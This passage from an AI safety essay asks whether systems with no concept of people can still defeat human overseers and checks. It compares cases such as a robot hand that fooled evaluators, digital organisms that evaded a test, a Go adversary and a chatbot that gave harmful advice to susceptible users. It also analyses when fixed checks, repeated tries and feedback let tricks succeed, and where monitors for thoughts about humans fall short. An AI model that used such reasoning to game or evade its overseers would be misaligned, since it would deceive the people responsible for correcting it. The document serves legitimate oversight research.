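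Training in a simulated world lets in the least knowledge of people, provided that the world contains no other agents. Zhang and colleagues' cooking program trained without people, yet what it learned about its partners' skill applied, at least loosely, to people. Leaving humans out of a simulation therefore doesn't prevent a system from learning something about agents that applies to humans. But a simulation without any other agents would be poor preparation for most jobs people want done.

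Researchers could test Kumar and Garrabrant's comparison much as O'Brien and colleagues tested their filter. They could train similar networks on each kind of data, then give them recordings of people and measure how much each network needs before it predicts people well. If the network trained on data from the simulated world needed only a few hours of recordings, its lack of knowledge about people would offer little protection once it operated among them.

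## Whether an implicit model is enough to defeat an overseer

A robot hand and a rice weed have both got past human checks, so a system with no concept of people can defeat some of those checks. For anyone who wants to keep an AI ignorant of people, it matters which other checks such a system can defeat, and especially whether it can defeat overseers who change what they look for.

The table compares the main cases. At grade 1 of agent modeling, a system treats another agent's effects as part of the environment. At grade 2 it has a variable for the agent's type, at grade 3 it predicts the agent's actions or view, and at grade 4 it attributes beliefs and goals to the agent. At grade 5 it has a general concept of agents with beliefs and goals.

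| System | Training objective | What varied among the other agents | Grade shown | Evidence | Success with unfamiliar agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess-move predictor | Predict game transcripts | Skill | 2 | Probe, and shifting the activations | Good on games outside the training data |
| Leela's network | Imitate its own search and forecast results | Very little, since it played itself | 1 (use of predicted replies unproven) | Probes and patching | A similar network is rated over 2600 on Lichess |
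| Libratus (poker) | Minimize regret against itself | Only its own changing strategy | 1 | How its algorithm works | Beat professionals |
| Cooking program, self-play | Score points with a copy of itself | Very little | 1 | Behavior | Poor with people |
| Cooking program, varied partners | Score points and predict the next state | Skill and habits | 2 | Probes and behavior | Good with people |
| Robot blocker | Beat one runner | Nothing | 1 | Behavior | Win rate fell from 86% to about 10% once the runner retrained |
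| Go ring adversary | Beat KataGo | Strength of the version it faced | 3, supplied by the researchers | Design of its search | Won 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other programs |
| Hidden-food agent | Eat food that a rival can't see | Rival's position and direction | Partly 3 | Probe | Not tested with a new kind of obstacle |
| Prisoner's dilemma agents | Score points | Strategy | 2 | Behavior | Good within the range of strategies in training |
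| ToMnet | Predict other agents' moves | Eyesight, memory and habits | Close to 4 | Behavior | Right about swaps it had never trained on |
| Language models | Predict text, usually with post-training | Nearly everything that varies among people | Partly 4 | Probes and patching | Uneven on altered stories |
| Robot hand | Maximize predicted human approval | Nothing | 1 | Behavior | Failed once evaluators could judge depth |
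| Digital organisms | Copy themselves without failing a test | The test's inputs, after the first repair | 1, plus a cue for the test in some | Behavior | A second trick worked until the test changed again |
| Rice-mimicking weed | Survive weeding (by selection) | Probably little | 1 | Genes and field trials | Not widespread where farmers weed by machine |
| Chatbot trained on ratings | Please simulated users | Which users reward harmful advice | 2 | Behavior | Tested only on simulated users |

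The systems with higher grades mostly had to deal with other agents who varied in ways that affected the score. The systems that got past a check are mostly at grade 1, partly because nobody looked for evidence of a higher grade. For example, no one has trained a probe on the robot hand.

The test cases in the two studies also differed greatly in how unfamiliar they were. Karvonen used games that the network had never seen but that came from the same website as its training data, while the Go adversary was tested against programs it had never played.

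### An argument in four steps

The case that an implicit model is enough to defeat an overseer can be put like this:

1. What overseers do affects the learner's objective, in ways that its data reveal.
2. Training favors responses to whatever predicts those effects.
3. An effective response need not represent the overseers as people.
4. The response still works on overseers who are new, or who adapt.

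If every step of the argument except the last is correct, a system can defeat the particular check it trained against. The last step is needed to conclude that the system is also a danger to whoever checks it next.

### Whether overseers leave a trace in training

In every case where something got past a check, the check could affect what evolved or was learned next. Farmers pulled up weeds, Ofria's test deleted fast copiers, and the evaluators' choices determined the robot hand's reward.

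But oversight can happen outside training. An auditor might examine a finished system once, without feeding the verdict back into training. Overseers might also step in so rarely that the system has little reason to learn about them. The world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues does not rule this out, because it guarantees little about unlikely events. Suppose that after a certain action, an inspector turns up 1 percent of the time. For an agent that can handle goals with up to 101 steps at a failure rate of 10 percent, the theorem allows an error of about 1.5 percentage points in that probability. Because that error is larger than the probability itself, the agent could act as if inspectors never came.

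But even a single audit can influence the system. If the system fails, its developers will probably change it and submit it again, a loop that *Thoughts on Human Models* warns about. The amount of information the system can gain this way depends on the number of verdicts. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, so ten audits can single out at most one design in about a thousand (2¹⁰ = 1,024), while a million verdicts can single out one from a vastly larger set.

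When a program does the checking, an adversary can get many verdicts quickly. Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against one victim for 20 million timesteps, which took only about eight hours on four processor cores. A person could not make that many judgments, but a program that imitates the person can, as the reward predictor did for the robot hand.

### Whether training favors a response

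Training favors information about an overseer only if it improves the score. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) covers when an agent needs such information. The agent sees only part of its environment and bets on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. Its regret is how far its chance of winning falls below the best possible chance, as a fraction of that best chance. The agent may act partly at random, and only its average performance has to be good.

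Suppose a trick gets past reviewer A 90 percent of the time and past reviewer B 10 percent of the time. The agent should bet on success with A and on failure with B. If its memory is the same in both situations, it has to bet the same way in both. Always betting on success costs it nothing with A. With B it wins 10 percent of the time when it could have won 90, a regret of 0.89, so its average regret is 0.44. In general, if the two chances are at least γ above and below one half, an agent that can't tell the situations apart has an average regret of at least

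$$\frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

Here γ is 0.4, which gives the same 0.44. An agent with an average regret of 0.05 can confuse the two reviewers in at most about 11 percent of cases, so it must have something like a variable for which reviewer it faces.

The result also shows that the agent needs little else. If the trick worked 60 percent of the time with A and 90 percent with B, the agent would be right to bet on success with both and could treat them as the same person. It wouldn't need to know the percentages either. Nayebi constructs pairs of environments with different probabilities but identical best bets, so even perfect betting doesn't reveal the probabilities. An agent has to encode them only if it must bet well at many different odds.

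A useful response still has to emerge during training, and Nayebi's theorems describe agents that already perform well. In the food-gathering game with fog, an agent learned to ignore an opponent model that would have helped it once the model was complete. This is a serious objection for the higher grades, where a half-formed model may be useless. The objection is weaker for simple responses that help at every stage, as when a weed that stands slightly more upright survives slightly more often.

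### Whether the response has to represent people

This step has the best support. One clear case would establish it, and the weed and the robot hand are both clear cases.

Richens and colleagues prove that agents that can achieve many different multi-step goals must have a world model. For these agents, the result refutes a 1991 argument they cite by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that intelligent behavior doesn't need explicit representations because the world is its own best model. But the agents' world model need not represent an overseer separately.

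A skeptic can object that these checks were easy to beat. The evaluators had one camera, the organisms' first test always used the same inputs, and the runner couldn't learn. A careful person, by contrast, would notice things nobody had planned to check.

But fixed checks are common in practice. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new problems. Libratus also beat careful people who could adapt.

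The poker result shows that beating attentive people doesn't always require a model of them. But Libratus played a game with fixed rules, whereas overseers can change the rules, as OpenAI did when it added white lines to the robot's scene. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often an AI could beat overseers without a model of them.

Even a system that tracks what an overseer believes may lack a concept of people. Language models handle outdated beliefs largely with the same parts that handle outdated photographs and copied lists in Python. A system could use similar parts to keep an accurate record of what its reviewer has seen.

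### Whether the response works on someone new

The argument is weakest here, at least for narrow learners. Besides doing poorly against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, the ring adversary won only 2.5 percent of games against the transformer-based program that Tseng and colleagues built. Its results also varied between versions of KataGo. When Wang and colleagues tested the adversary at different stages of its training, the stages that beat the newest version did poorly against an early one, and an adversary that beat the early version did poorly against later ones. They conclude that different versions have their own weaknesses.

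Simple remedies also often worked against a fixed response. The white lines ended the robot's hovering trick, and retraining made the runner much harder to topple. A little training against rings made KataGo almost immune to the original ring adversary.

The ring adversary's old attack failed against the repaired KataGo, and it needed many new games with known results to develop another that worked. After this training, it again won nearly half its games, and 17.5 percent even when KataGo used 100,000 visits. A defender of the argument can cite this recovery, but if the adversary had been unable to practice against the repaired program, KataGo's developers would have faced only the attack they had already fixed.

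Going back to an old check may be riskier than introducing a new one. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of attack and defense, the newer adversaries could generally also beat earlier versions of KataGo. Wang and colleagues' retrained adversary was a partial exception, since it won less often against the network it had originally beaten, but it still won more than half its games.

### The conflict between the last two steps

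A response that keeps working under many kinds of change requires more knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove this for an agent that knows what has changed in its environment but can't retrain. If it still makes nearly the best decisions after any of a large set of changes, it must have learned an approximate causal model, a model of which variables affect which others and how strongly. The better its decisions, the more accurate the model must be.

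Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. She can't experiment on them to find out what works now. To keep making good decisions, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

The same reasoning applies to a system that submits designs to a reviewer. Her verdict depends on what the drawings show, how much time she has and whether a colleague has warned her about a certain trick. A system that still chose the best design when any of these changed would have to know how each affects her verdict. That knowledge would make up much of a model of the reviewer, probably at the third grade or above.

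The claim that a response needs little knowledge of overseers conflicts with the claim that it works on new ones. Each claim is true of some systems, but it's harder to find one system for which both are true.

The theorem covers only decisions that don't influence the environment, such as classifying an image, though Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended. An agent that copes with fewer kinds of change may have a less complete model. The theorem also applies only when the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. Libratus avoids the conflict because one strategy is safe against every opponent. Similarly, on a small scale, the later digital organisms performed tasks half the time, which gave them a chance of passing the test whatever inputs it used.

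A model of one reviewer is also different from a concept of people. The system could treat her as a mechanism that turns drawings, time and warnings into verdicts. The proof does not require it to recognize the cleaner as the same sort of thing as the reviewer.

### What changes when a system can plan

The argument so far depends on training finding the response by rewarding it. A system that can plan may not need that reward, because it can use a model to compare actions it has never tried. It might therefore get past a check on the first attempt.

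Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough, without further data, to find good decisions for any goal that depends on the same variables. A system could therefore learn how reviewers react while it does honest work and later use that knowledge against them, even if training never favored doing so.

Long plans require an accurate model. An agent might be able to pursue goals with up to 1,001 steps but be guaranteed to succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. If the true probability of some transition is 0.7, the bound of Richens and colleagues implies that even this agent must encode it to within about 0.07. However, the theorem assumes that the probabilities stay fixed, so it doesn't cover an overseer who learns.

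Planning can't make up for everything a system hasn't learned. The later Go adversaries won far more games with search than without it, but in Wang and colleagues' tests, using more than 600 visits per move didn't help and may have hurt. They think the strategy doesn't benefit from looking further ahead. Another possible reason is that the adversary's search treated KataGo as if it weren't searching, and more search can't correct that mistake.

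### What changes when a system keeps learning

Weis and colleagues trained prisoner's dilemma agents that could adjust to an opponent within a single game. They point out that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, train on diverse behavior and naturally adapt in this way. Overseers of a system that adapts this way couldn't rely on a new check for long if the check resembled something from training and the system could see the verdicts.

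The ability to adapt to another agent can also work against the system. One agent learned to extort an adaptable agent by influencing what it adapted to, and overseers might be able to do something similar. A check that ends the episode at the first failure would also give the system little to adapt to.

The hardest case for anyone who relies on a system's ignorance is one that can form new concepts after training. Shah worried that a much smarter system would learn about humans very quickly once it had a reason to. Some evidence supports part of this worry, since language models that lacked knowledge of biological weapons could still use it when a passage supplied it. But that is far from forming a concept of people from scratch, and in the experiments with vintage language models, the models went only modestly beyond their training data. If a system could form that concept after training,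 its ignorance would be temporary, and it would no longer matter much whether an implicit model is enough.

### The conditions that decide the matter

Whether a system without a concept of people can defeat an overseer depends mainly on how many tries it gets against a fixed check, whether the check's verdicts feed back into the system, how the overseers vary during training, and whether the check changes later.

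Suppose a system gains 10 points from a trick if nobody notices it and loses 50 if somebody does. The trick gains points on average as long as the chance of getting caught is below one in six. If a fixed check catches 10 percent of attempts, the average gain is 4 points. With enough tries and feedback, a system can learn to use the trick without learning who is checking or how.

Many tries can reveal weaknesses that ordinary scrutiny misses. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no player had exploited its weakness with rings of stones before the adversary did.

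Now suppose half of the overseers catch the trick 5 percent of the time and the other half catch it 40 percent of the time.

| What the system does | Average points |
|---|---|
| Always uses the trick | −3.5 |
| Never uses the trick | 0 |
| Uses it only with the lenient overseers | +3.5 |

Varying the overseers protects against a trick only when the system can't tell which kind of overseer it is facing, because then it does best to give up the trick. If something distinguishes the overseers in advance, training rewards the system for representing the overseer's type, as the chatbot that encouraged only susceptible users seems to have learned to do.

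Changing the check has the most effect after training stops. If the catch rate rises from 10 to 30 percent, the trick now loses 8 points per attempt on average, but a system that has learned only that the trick gains points will keep using it and getting caught. If training continues with the new verdicts, the system can drop the trick or find a better one.

The change also has to be the right one. More information helped the robot hand's evaluators, but the runner did far better when it couldn't see the adversary. More information would never hurt an ideal reasoner, as Gleave and colleagues note, but it can hurt an imperfect check because each added input gives an attacker something else to manipulate.

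### What a monitor for thoughts about humans could show

Suppose overseers had a perfect version of the detector for thoughts about humans that Garrabrant hoped for. They would have no reason to expect it to flag the robot hand or the digital organisms. If it found no thoughts about humans in a system, that system might still be able to defeat a check.

A detector for thoughts about humans might also be too narrow. It might miss, for example, the cooking program's estimate of its partners' skill, which also applied loosely to people. Garrabrant also worried, though less, about systems that reason about agents in general.

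Garrabrant's side has a good reply. Much of what people fear from a powerful AI is planned manipulation, such as persuading an engineer to turn off a safeguard or telling two colleagues different lies because they know different things. It's hard to see how a system could plan this without some idea of what those people believe and want. None of the narrow systems that got past a check could have planned this kind of manipulation.

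Such plans are especially dangerous because they might work the first time. A system that knows nothing about people mostly has to learn by trial and error what gets past them, and overseers may notice its failed attempts. A clean result from the detector would therefore be most reassuring for a system that has had few tries against its overseers and little feedback from them, and much less so after a million automatically scored attempts against the same check.
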